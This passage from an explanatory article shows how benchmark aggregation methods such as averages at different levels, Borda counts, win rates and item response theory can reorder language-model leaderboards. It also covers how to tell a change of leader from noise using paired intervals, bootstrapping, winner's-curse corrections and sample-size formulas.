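|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its questions | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Equal for every dataset | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Equal for every task | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

A wins if larger datasets have more votes, B wins if every dataset has one vote, and C wins if every task has the same total vote. The question-level, dataset-level and task-level averages give the same three winners.

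*MMTEB* gives each dataset one vote. Classification has 43 of the 132 datasets in the multilingual suite, so it has 33% of the votes, the same as its weight in the dataset-level average. If the eight tasks in the task-level average had equal votes instead, classification's share would fall to 12.5%.

Rofin and colleagues offer two ways to give each task equal weight. One divides a single vote among the datasets in a task. The other ranks the models within each task, then counts each ranking as one vote. The two methods can produce different rankings even with the same task weights, because the second converts results to ranks twice and loses information each time. In a test of seven small models, the researchers gave accuracy 40% of the weight, computational efficiency 30% and fairness 30%. A weighted Borda count put DistilBERT first, while the two-step version put ALBERT first.

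Borda counts can produce very different rankings depending on whether the votes are combined in one step or two. Colombo and colleagues compared both methods on nine collections of generated text that several metrics had scored. The one-step count treated each metric's scores on each text as a vote. The two-step count first combined the texts into one ranking per metric, then counted each of those rankings as a vote. The two methods' results were at most weakly correlated, with a Kendall's tau between −0.08 and 0.28. Since the metrics scored the same texts, they should have had equal numbers of votes in the one-step count, so the disagreement probably comes from the two-step count's extra conversion to ranks.

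Changing the weights can also change which system wins by pairwise majority. When every SuperGLUE dataset counted equally, Rofin and colleagues found no system that beat all the others. But for 10 of the 22 systems, they found weights under which that system at least tied with every other system. T5, for example, did so only when all the weight was on two of the datasets.

### What ranks leave out

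Ranks don't reflect the size of a win, so using them sometimes changes the leader when reweighting the averages would not. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares general-purpose language models with specialised embedding models on five tasks. Of the 20 models listed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest task-level average, at 77.6. It would also have the highest dataset-level average, at 78.0 to the runner-up's 77.7. But if the models are ranked on each task and the five rankings count equally, Gemini falls to fourth and Qwen3-Embedding-8B comes first.

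| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gemini's gap | Rivals Gemini beats | Rivals Qwen beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.1 | −4.9 | 9 | 16.5 |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 65.9 | +0.7 | 18 | 16 |
| Semantic similarity | 88.5 | 88.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Pair classification | 83.2 | 86.5 | −3.3 | 2 | 16.5 |
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 54.2 | +10.3 | 19 | 13 |
| Mean score or total rivals beaten | 77.6 | 77.0 | +0.6 | 64.5 | 78.5 |

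Gemini leads Qwen by 10.3 points in retrieval but has only six more wins, because few models score between them. In pair classification, Gemini trails Qwen by 3.3 points and has 14.5 fewer wins (a tie counts as half a win), because most models have almost the same score. Someone building a search engine would probably care more about the retrieval gap. Someone who suspects that the retrieval scores are on an inflated scale might prefer the ranks.

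*MMTEB*'s multilingual suite has a similar disagreement lower in the ranking. Multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth with 830 Borda points, and multilingual-e5-small ranks seventh with 784. But e5-small has the higher dataset-level average, 55.5 to 52.0, and the higher task-level average, 55.2 to 51.1. The Borda gap is about a third of a place per dataset. Since e5-small trails in places but leads the dataset-level average by 3.5 points, its score margin per place must have been larger where it beat mpnet-base than where it lost.

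Across *MMTEB*'s three suites, switching from the dataset-level average to the Borda count reverses the order of 6 of the 198 pairs of models, while switching to the task-level average reverses only 2. Within each suite, all three methods rank the same model first. Three of the six reversals are in the Indic suite, where LaBSE, a model built for matching translations, has a higher dataset-level average than both GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct but ranks below them by Borda count.

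### Which column decides first place on MTEB

MTEB ranks models by Borda count and also shows the two averages. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) calls the Borda rank the leaderboard's official ranking metric. On March 10, 2025, the model it describes was first on the multilingual leaderboard by Borda count and by both averages.

In November 2025, KaLM-Embedding, the developer of another leading model, published a table of ten models from the multilingual leaderboard. CodeSOTA's *MTEB evidence for choosing embeddings* (2026) reproduces it as a historical snapshot. The top five were:

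| Borda rank | Model | Dataset-level average | Task-level average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 | 72.32 | 62.51 |
| 2 | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 69.46 | 61.09 |
| 3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.58 | 61.69 |
| 4 | gemini-embedding-001 | 68.37 | 59.59 |
| 5 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 69.45 | 60.86 |

KaLM's model leads in every column, but second place depends on the method. The Borda count puts llama-embed-nemotron-8b second, while both averages put Qwen3-Embedding-8B second. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, the Borda count and each average order 4 differently, and the two averages order 2 differently from each other.

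A month earlier, which model ranked first probably depended on the column. In *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025) describe their model as the state of the art on the leaderboard as of October 21, 2025. That fits the Borda column, where only KaLM's later model ranks above it, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B was ahead of it by either average.

A Borda rank also depends on models the reader may not care about. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) compares models with fewer than 500 million parameters, but the ranks in its English table come from a Borda count against every model on the leaderboard, whatever its size. A large model that scores between two small ones on some datasets can therefore affect which small one ranks higher.

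### A third model can decide between two others

In the five-dataset example, B beats A by 7 Borda points to 6. If C is removed from the leaderboard, A gets one point from each of three datasets and B gets one from each of the other two, so A wins by 3 to 2. Removing C reverses the result without changing A, B or their relative order on any dataset.

C helps B because it ranks just below B on every dataset. On the two datasets where B beats A, C is between them and widens B's advantage to two points. On the three where A beats B, C is below both, so A's advantage is only one point. A company could exploit this by submitting weaker versions of its own model.

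This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. Early versions of HELM, a suite of language tests from Stanford University, ranked models by mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* found that HELM's top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

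Rofin and colleagues measured how common such changes are. They ranked two random systems from GLUE, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the original two changed. Over 50 repetitions, the order changed an average of 8.0 times with the Borda count, 2.8 times with the Copeland rule and never with the mean. The Copeland rule is more stable than the Borda count, but it leaves more systems tied.

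Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of elections, shows that no voting method can avoid all such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for leaderboards. With at least three models and three datasets, no method that uses only ranks can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- No single dataset determines the overall order by itself.
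- If every dataset ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the datasets order those two.
- The method produces a ranking whatever the datasets' individual rankings are.

The Borda count and the mean win rate break the third condition, as the example with C shows. Pairwise majority meets it but breaks the fourth, because its results can form a circle. The Kemeny consensus always produces a ranking, but when the majorities form a circle, the order of two models can depend on the other models.

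The theorem does not cover the plain mean of raw scores, which uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Adding a third model can't change the difference between two models' means. But taking the mean requires assuming that a point on one dataset is worth as much as a point on another, and voting was meant to avoid that assumption.

HELM's maintainers first used the mean win rate because the tests had different metrics. In 2025, they used the mean score instead for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot when scores change slightly.

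### Diverse benchmarks are easier to reorder

If every dataset ranked the models the same way, reweighting the datasets or adding models could not change the order of the existing models. A suite whose datasets rank models differently gives more information but leaves more room for reversals. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

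Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when all the datasets agree on the ranking, to 1, when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For benchmarks that average scores, they measured stability by simulating random errors in the answer keys. Replacing half of a dataset's answers with random ones roughly halves every gap between models on that dataset. This has the same effect as halving the dataset's weight, so the experiment is a search for the weights that change the ranking most. A dataset's weight could fall to a hundredth of its original value or lower.

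| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Across the benchmarks, diversity has a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that change order. The Open LLM Leaderboard combines commonsense reasoning, mathematics and science questions, whereas GLUE's datasets are more alike. The leaderboard's entries also vary more, because almost anyone can submit a model.

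These are close to worst cases, since the researchers searched for the most damaging weights. No maintainer would cut a dataset's weight by 99% and still call the result an overall score. But even when every dataset on the Open LLM Leaderboard had to keep at least half its weight, the researchers could still reverse 13% of pairs and move one model by about 45 places out of 100.

For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of models and looked for the set of weaker models that would most change their order. On one test of image generators, adding weaker models reversed the order of 40% of the pairs of top models. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the table of top models. With 26 models in the full table, the top fifth is about five models, so this means a move of two places.

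The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs is weaker for these benchmarks, at 0.61. The researchers had to estimate some missing results to calculate diversity.

### Training on the test

Developers can raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's questions. How many datasets they would need depends on the ranking method. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum for every model on the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard leaderboards. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tests. The researchers counted each subject and each test as one dataset. They assumed that training on a dataset raises a model's score there to 100% and doesn't affect its other scores.

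| Ranking method | Median on MMLU (22 models, 57 datasets) | Median on BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A simplified case shows why win rates are harder to manipulate. Suppose the leader scores 70 on each of 24 datasets and another model scores 40. The second model needs 24 × 30 = 720 more points to match the leader's total. If training on a dataset raises its score there to 100, it gains 60 points each time, so 12 datasets are enough because the perfect scores make up for the weak ones.

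Now suppose the ranking uses win rates, and the leader beats 95% of its rivals on every dataset while the other model beats 50%. Over 24 datasets, the other model is 24 × 45 = 1,080 percentage points behind. Training on a dataset adds at most 50 points, so it has to train on 22 of them to take the lead. A few perfect scores aren't enough, because first place on a dataset gives a model only 5 points more than the leader already has there.

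The medians describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. Developers with a model near the top have more to gain and need less improvement to get there. On MMLU, training on five or fewer subjects would take three of the 22 models to first place under the mean but only one under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding shares of models are 0.98% under the mean and 0.49% under the mean win rate. Pairwise majority is slightly safer there, at 0.33%, even though its median is much lower.

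Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of datasets and models grows. Their proof treats the problem as a form of bribery, in which a campaigner pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots. The problem's difficulty offers little practical protection, because real leaderboards are small enough for standard software to find the answer. The researchers used such software for their own results.

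The study's assumptions favour a developer who cheats. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a model's score less than the study assumes and lower its scores on other tests. The study also covers only one kind of manipulation. The mean win rate resists training on the test better than the plain mean does, but a developer can raise a model's win rate by submitting weaker copies of it, which has no effect on its plain mean.

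### Ability estimates

Item response theory, which test designers use for school and professional exams, estimates a hidden ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

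Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Ability makes little difference when $a_j$ is near zero, but when it is high, strong models almost always succeed and weak ones almost always fail.

Once the researchers know $a_j$ and $b_j$ for each question, they look for the ability that makes a model's answers most likely. Let $u_{ij}$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

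$$\sum_j a_j\, u_{ij} = \sum_j a_j\, p_{ij}$$

The left-hand side is the number of correct answers, with each question weighted by its discrimination. The right-hand side rises with ability, so a model with a higher weighted count has a higher ability estimate. For models that have answered the same questions, ranking by ability is therefore the same as ranking by a weighted question-level average. If all the questions had the same discrimination, the ranking would match the one from the plain question-level average.

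The discriminations come from the results of other models. A question has high discrimination if models that do well on the rest of the suite tend to answer it correctly. In a suite with many coding questions and a few legal ones, the rest of the suite is mostly coding. A legal question that models good at coding often get wrong will therefore have low discrimination and count for little. The legal questions would then have even less influence than their number suggests.

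For example, suppose a suite has 100 coding questions and 50 legal ones. Model A answers 80 coding and 20 legal questions correctly, and model B answers 70 and 40. B leads by 110 correct answers to 100. If the coding questions have a discrimination of 1.5 and the legal ones 0.5, A's weighted total is 130 and B's is 125, so A has the higher estimated ability. A different mix of questions could have reversed these weights.

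Hofmann and colleagues estimated the abilities of 102 models from their results on six benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and other subjects. Fitting one ability per model for all six benchmarks gave worse results than fitting a separate one for each. But separate abilities give each model six scores, and anyone who wants an overall ranking still has to decide how to weight them.

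Within a benchmark, the method works well. The researchers tested whether the rank of a model on one benchmark, at various stages of training, predicted its rank on another that tests a similar skill. With 10 randomly chosen questions, the average error was 20.0 places using plain accuracy and 14.1 using estimated ability. The error fell to 10.1 when the software also chose questions to suit each model, giving harder ones to models that were doing well. With 500 questions, the gap was smaller, with an average error of 9.1 places using plain accuracy and 8.3 using the method.

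Choosing questions this way also changes the mix. The software picks the question with the most information about the model's ability, which is

$$a_j^2\, p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$$

Choosing questions by how much information they provide favours those that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. Information also depends on the square of a question's discrimination, so a question with half the discrimination of another provides a quarter of the information at the same chance of success. Subjects whose questions have low discrimination may then hardly appear in the test, and two models may face quite different mixes of subjects.

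Questions with low discrimination are often faulty. In samples of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included an average of 0.75 questions with wrong answer keys, while the adaptive method included 0.01. But a sound question can also have low discrimination if it tests a skill largely unrelated to the rest of the benchmark. The formula gives little weight to both kinds, so someone has to read the questions to find out which are faulty.

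The estimates also depend on which models supplied the original results. If none of the 102 models could answer a question, the method cannot estimate how hard it is, and all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach these questions, and its ability estimate would then be a poor measure of how far ahead it was. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulties and discriminations regularly as new models appear. Each refit can change the weights of the questions, which can change the order of models even if their answers stay the same.

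## When is a change of leader more than noise?

A change of leader is more than noise if one model's lead under the first average and the other model's lead under the second are both larger than chance is likely to produce. The leads depend partly on chance because the questions in a dataset are a sample of those its makers could have written, and the datasets in a suite are a sample of those that could have represented each task. Having more questions per dataset reduces the first source of uncertainty, but only having more datasets reduces the second.

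*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on that population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) adds that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so running the test again can also change the score. Both sources of noise matter to most leaderboard users, because they care about questions that aren't on the test. Someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as a set of open research problems, can ignore the sampling of questions and count only the variation in answers.

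### Equal weights can raise the noise

If a dataset has $n_d$ questions, weight $w_d$ and marks with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and the questions are independent, the variance of the overall score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \sum_d w_d^2\, \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n_d}$$

When answers are marked right or wrong, $\sigma_d^2$ is $s_d(1 - s_d)$, where $s_d$ is the score written as a fraction. The square root of the total is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Because the formula squares the weights, a small dataset with a large weight can contribute most of the noise.

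This happens to model C in the three-model example, which leads only at task level:

| Average | C's score | Standard error | Equivalent number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-level | 67.1 | 1.2 | 1,400 |
| Dataset-level | 68.8 | 1.9 | 615 |
| Task-level | 72.5 | 1.8 | 545 |

In the task-level average, the 200 questions of task 2 carry half the weight and supply 60% of the variance. The last column is $1/\sum_d (w_d^2/n_d)$, the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision if marks varied equally on every dataset. By that measure, weighting the tasks equally has the same effect as throwing away 855 of the 1,400 questions. (C's standard error is still slightly lower at task level than at dataset level, because its marks vary less on the dataset where it scores 80.)

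When marks are equally variable across questions, no weighting is less noisy than the question-level average. That isn't a reason to prefer it, because it estimates success on a different mix of work than other weightings do.

The formula understates the noise when questions come in related groups. In the reading test DROP, many questions share a passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several marks. Miller calculated standard errors for real models, treating each passage as a single draw, and the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

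### Why to compare models question by question

The standard error of each model's score isn't enough to judge the gap between two models. Both took the same test, so if the questions happened to be hard, both scores fell. For each question, we can subtract one model's mark from the other's and use the variance of these differences in place of $\sigma_d^2$:

$$\sigma_{A-B}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

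Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' marks. It is usually positive, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a paired comparison has less noise than one that ignores the pairing.

Pairing the models' scores can determine whether a lead is distinguishable from noise. C leads B by 5.0 points in the task-level average. Without pairing, the standard error of that gap is 2.7 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3, so B could be the better model. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.4 on each dataset, pairing reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero.

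Wang measured these correlations indirectly by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. The variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's marks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. So when only the scores on a right-or-wrong test are available, the standard error of the gap between two models can be roughly estimated as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is 1.8 points if both score 79% on 500 questions.

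Repeating the test and averaging each question's marks reduces the noise further. HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 questions. Wang calculates that, without pairing, two models scoring near 50% on it must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps so much because, on most tests he examined, variation in the answers contributed more to the paired noise than the choice of questions did.

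Even a paired interval does not account for some choices that affect scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) surveys ten benchmarks and finds none that separates out variation due to prompt wording. It concludes that such variation can make the order of closely spaced models impossible to interpret.

### Resampling questions and resampling datasets

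Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing results thousands of times. Each time, an analyst draws a new set of results with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gaps between the models' averages. The spread of those gaps gives an interval, and the share of draws in which each model comes first shows how secure the lead is.

An analyst can account for the choice of questions by resampling questions within each dataset, keeping all the models' marks on a question together to preserve the pairing, and for the choice of datasets by resampling whole datasets. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resamples questions for the interval on each dataset and whole datasets for the interval on the overall mean. The leader, TGTree, came first in only 52% of the resamples of datasets, and its closest rival,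 Pause-2, came first in 42%. When the researchers left out the BoolQ dataset, TGTree's share fell to 27% and Pause-2's rose to 67%. Much of TGTree's lead therefore depends on including BoolQ, and adding questions to the existing datasets wouldn't change that.

For a task-level average, each draw should keep the number of datasets in each task fixed. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, does this for its research categories. It reports the variation between repeated runs separately, because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies.

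Resampling at too low a level makes the intervals too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) covers agents that operate software, with several scenarios per app and several attempts per scenario. Resampling only the attempts ignores differences between scenarios, so the paper first draws scenarios and then draws attempts within them. It does this separately for each app and gives every app equal weight in the overall score.

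Neither kind of bootstrap helps if a task has only one dataset. Every draw for that task returns the same dataset, so the simulation shows no variation at all, although another dataset might have given a very different result. The variance of a task-level gap, including the choice of datasets, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(G_{\text{task}}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\tau_k^2}{m_k} + \frac{1}{m_k^2}\sum_{d \in k}\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n_d}\right)$$

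where $\tau_k^2$ measures how much the true gap between the two models varies among datasets that could test task $k$, and $\sigma_d^2$ is now the variance of the paired differences. Estimating $\tau_k^2$ takes at least two datasets. English MTEB has only one summarisation dataset, so nobody can tell from the suite how much that part of the task-level average would change with a different one.

In the three-model example, C trails B by 5, 20 and 20 points on the datasets of task 1 and leads by 25 on the only dataset of task 2. The spread among the first three contributes 2.5 points to the standard error of the overall gap. One dataset is too few to estimate the spread for task 2, but if its possible datasets vary as much as those of task 1, they contribute another 4.3 points. Added in quadrature, the two contributions give a standard error of 5.0, so C's 5-point overall lead is only one standard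 error. The data support C's lead on these four datasets, but not the broader claim that C leads on the two tasks in general.

### SWE-bench's top ten

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) tested how many pairs of agents a public leaderboard can put in order when the weights change. His main case was SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. He recalculated the published score, a question-level average, with equal weight for every repository.

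His procedure gives each pair of entries the first of these five labels that applies:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The new weights cover work on which one entry has no results |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert marks and automatic marks favour different entries |
| Underpowered | The interval for the gap under the new weights includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The new weights give a clear winner opposite to the published order, or clearly move the gap by more than 2 points |
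| Stable | None of the above |

The 2-point margin excludes differences too small to matter in practice. It applies to the estimated gap, while the interval only has to exclude zero. A pair can therefore be labeled underpowered because its gap is small, and then more questions might not change the label.

Huang first tested the procedure on simulated results where the correct label was known. It gave the right label in at least 95.7% of runs in each of five scenarios. A simpler rule called a pair target-sensitive whenever the estimated gap changed by more than a threshold. It mislabelled 47 of 300 stable cases because changing the weights shifts noisy estimates even when the true order is secure.

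The ten SWE-bench entries with the highest published scores form 45 pairs, of which 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. The new weights changed the score gap by at least 1 point in 38 pairs and by at least 5 points in 7, but the intervals were usually too wide to show which entry was better.

Those labels use a separate 95% interval for each pair. With 45 intervals, a few would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if all ten entries were equally good. Huang therefore calculated simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to contain the true differences for all 45 pairs at once 95% of the time. All of them included zero.

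Giving every repository equal weight changes which entry ranks first. In the published ranking, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus is tied for first at 79.2%, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code has 78.8%. With equal weights, TRAE has the highest score of all 134 entries, at 78.0%, and Live-SWE-agent has 76.8%. But both leads, 0.4 and 1.2 points, are below the margin, and the 95% intervals for the two reweighted scores are almost the same, at 69.4% to 84.6% and 69.0% to 83.3%.

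Those intervals extend about 7 points either way, while the variance formula gives about 3.6 points for the published scores. Equal weighting roughly doubles the uncertainty here because small repositories count as much as large ones. This is partly why so many pairs are unresolved.

Huang also examined four other agent leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Units given equal weight | Largest change in any score | Underpowered pairs |
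|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repositories | 12.0 points | 39 of 45 |
| DataAgentBench | Datasets | 9.2 points | 10 of 28 |
| AgentRewardBench | Benchmarks | 5.1 points | 2 of 6 |
| Open Agent | Benchmarks | 2.7 points | 0 of 66 |
| tau2-bench | Domains | 2.2 points | 6 of 6 |

The leader stayed the same on DataAgentBench, AgentRewardBench and Open Agent. Open Agent publishes only aggregate scores, so its 66 stable pairs passed a weaker test that leaves out the uncertainty from individual questions. On AgentRewardBench, one agent had no results for one of the four groups of tests, so Huang gave equal weight to the other three. Changing the weights didn't change the order of the agents, but the order did depend on the grader, with experts ranking Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and GPT-4o-mini ranking GPT-4o first.

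Huang concludes that, across these leaderboards, changing the weights and allowing for uncertainty leaves close comparisons unresolved more often than it reverses them. When two neighbouring models swap places after reweighting, the swap is usually weak evidence about either model.

### How far the weights must move

For a lead that is larger than the noise, a reader may still want to know how much it depends on the weights. Huang's sign-flip radius is the smallest change of weights that brings the gap to zero. If $\pi_0$ is the original set of weights, $\pi$ a new set and $d_x$ the gap on task $x$, the radius is

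$$\rho_0 = \min_{\pi} \sum_x |\pi_x - \pi_{0,x}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x \pi_x d_x \le 0$$

The sum counts moved weight twice, once where it is subtracted and once where it is added, so a radius of 0.25 means moving 12.5% of the total weight.

With two tasks, the radius follows from the flip weight. In the earlier example with gaps of +4 and −10, the first task has 80% of the weight in the dataset-level average, and the flip weight is 71.4%. Reaching it moves 8.6% of the weight, so the radius is 0.17. In general, for a lead $G$ made up of a win by $a$ points on one task and a loss by $b$ on the other,

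$$\rho_0 = \frac{2G}{a+b}$$

Switching this suite from the dataset-level to the task-level average moves 30% of the weight, more than three times the amount needed to erase the lead.

With more tasks, the smallest change in weights that erases a lead moves weight from the leader's largest win to its largest loss. In Turk's clinical benchmark, Grok 4.20's largest win over GPT-5 is on surgery, and its largest loss is on deleted biomarkers. Moving 17% of the weight from surgery to deleted biomarkers would erase Grok's pooled lead, which gives a radius of 0.34. Weighting the five families equally moves almost twice as much weight and only just erases the lead, because much of that weight goes to families where the two models are nearly level.

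If one model leads on every task, the radius is infinite. But the radius is calculated as if the measured gaps were exact, so it doesn't measure probability. A large radius calculated from a few dozen questions may be due to the particular questions used.

### The winner's curse

Part of the top model's score is probably luck. If several models are equally good, the one whose strengths happened to match the questions comes first, and its score overstates what it would get on new questions. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

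*SOTA or Luck?* estimates the overstatement by bootstrapping. For SWE-bench Verified, it repeatedly draws 268 of the 500 problems, with replacement. For each draw, it finds the model with the highest score and subtracts that model's score on the full test from its score in the draw. It then averages these differences and scales the result to 500 problems. The draws are smaller than the full test so that tiny gaps in the original table, which may be luck, have less influence on which model wins.

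The correction lowers the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. The paper groups entries into tiers by whether their plausible ranks overlap, and the top tier has 13 of the 173 entries. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of the benchmarks have more than one model in the top tier.

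To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's questions and scored them on the other half. On average, the winner's score was overstated by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction can subtract too much when the leader really is well ahead. In a simulation with a 10-point gap, it took 0.18 points from a winner whose score was barely inflated.

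The winner's curse is worst on short tests, and averaging by task can give those tests more weight. The largest adjustment was for LiveBench's instruction-following category, which has 50 questions and 19 of 81 models sharing the top tier. Those questions are 16% of the 318 in the analysis. Giving LiveBench's three categories equal weight would raise their share to a third and bring more luck into the overall score.

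Choosing among averages adds another round of selection. A developer who calculates all three and publishes the one that puts its own model first has picked the most favourable of three noisy results. An interval calculated for that average alone doesn't account for this choice.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared questions needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability in a test at the usual 5% level:

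$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_{A-B}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% probability. For two models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1,028 questions. Kotawala warns that some common calculators return a figure for each group in an unpaired comparison. Multiplying that figure by $1 - \rho$ to allow for pairing gives 515, about half the correct number.

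Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models that score near 79% and differ by 2 points would need about 3,300 questions, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the test has fewer than the required number of questions, $N^*$, or equivalently if the gap is under 2.80 standard errors. This is stricter than an ordinary significance test, so a gap can be statistically significant and still be unresolved. Of 40 comparisons of five models on four tests, 11 were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5.

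On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten could not be distinguished from noise. The count rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for correlation between results on questions in the same subject. The fourth-placed model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, and if the questions were independent, 433 would be enough to detect that lead. But the lead is concentrated in certain subjects, and if the 14 subjects are treated as a sample of those the test might have covered, the number needed rises to 13,621. For someone who wants exactly these 14 subjects in these proportions, that correction doesn't apply and the lead is secure.

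A task-level average needs more questions when dataset sizes are unequal, but the extra questions can be added where they reduce the standard error most. In the three-model example, adding 200 questions to task 2 would cut C's task-level standard error from 1.8 points to 1.5, while adding 1,000 to the large dataset in task 1 would leave it at 1.8.

Comparing many models also raises the sample size needed. Kotawala's strictest correction for 40 comparisons multiplies it by 2.11. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a milder correction, Holm's method, to every pair, so that a user can't report only the pairs that came out well.

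### Classing a reversal

These methods can be combined into a procedure for deciding whether two models really change places between two averages:

1. Before looking at the results, choose both sets of weights, the smallest gap that matters and whether the claim concerns these datasets or the tasks they represent.
2. Check that both models have results on every dataset that has weight in either average.
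3. Calculate the gap under each average with a paired 95% interval, keeping related questions together. If the claim concerns tasks, include the variation between datasets. A task with only one dataset then needs an assumption about that variation.
4. If the claim is about first place, compare each leader with all its rivals and widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.
5. Count a model as the winner under an average only if the interval excludes zero and the gap is at least as large as the chosen minimum.

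The reversal is supported if each model wins under one of the averages. It is absent if the same model wins under both. In every other case it is unresolved, even if the same model scores higher under both averages.

The three-model example has one pair in each class, using a minimum gap of 2 points and a correlation of 0.4 between models' marks:

| Models | Averages compared | Gap under the first | Gap under the second | Reversal |
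|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Question-level, task-level | A by 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | C by 7.5 (3.3 to 11.7) | Supported |
| B and C | Question-level, dataset-level | B by 2.9 (0.2 to 5.5) | B by 5.0 (1.2 to 8.8) | Absent |
| A and B | Dataset-level, task-level | B by 6.3 (2.4 to 10.1) | B by 2.5 (−1.9 to 6.9) | Unresolved |

These classes apply only to the four datasets in the example. For the tasks in general, C's lead over B could be noise, as the calculation with borrowed variation showed.

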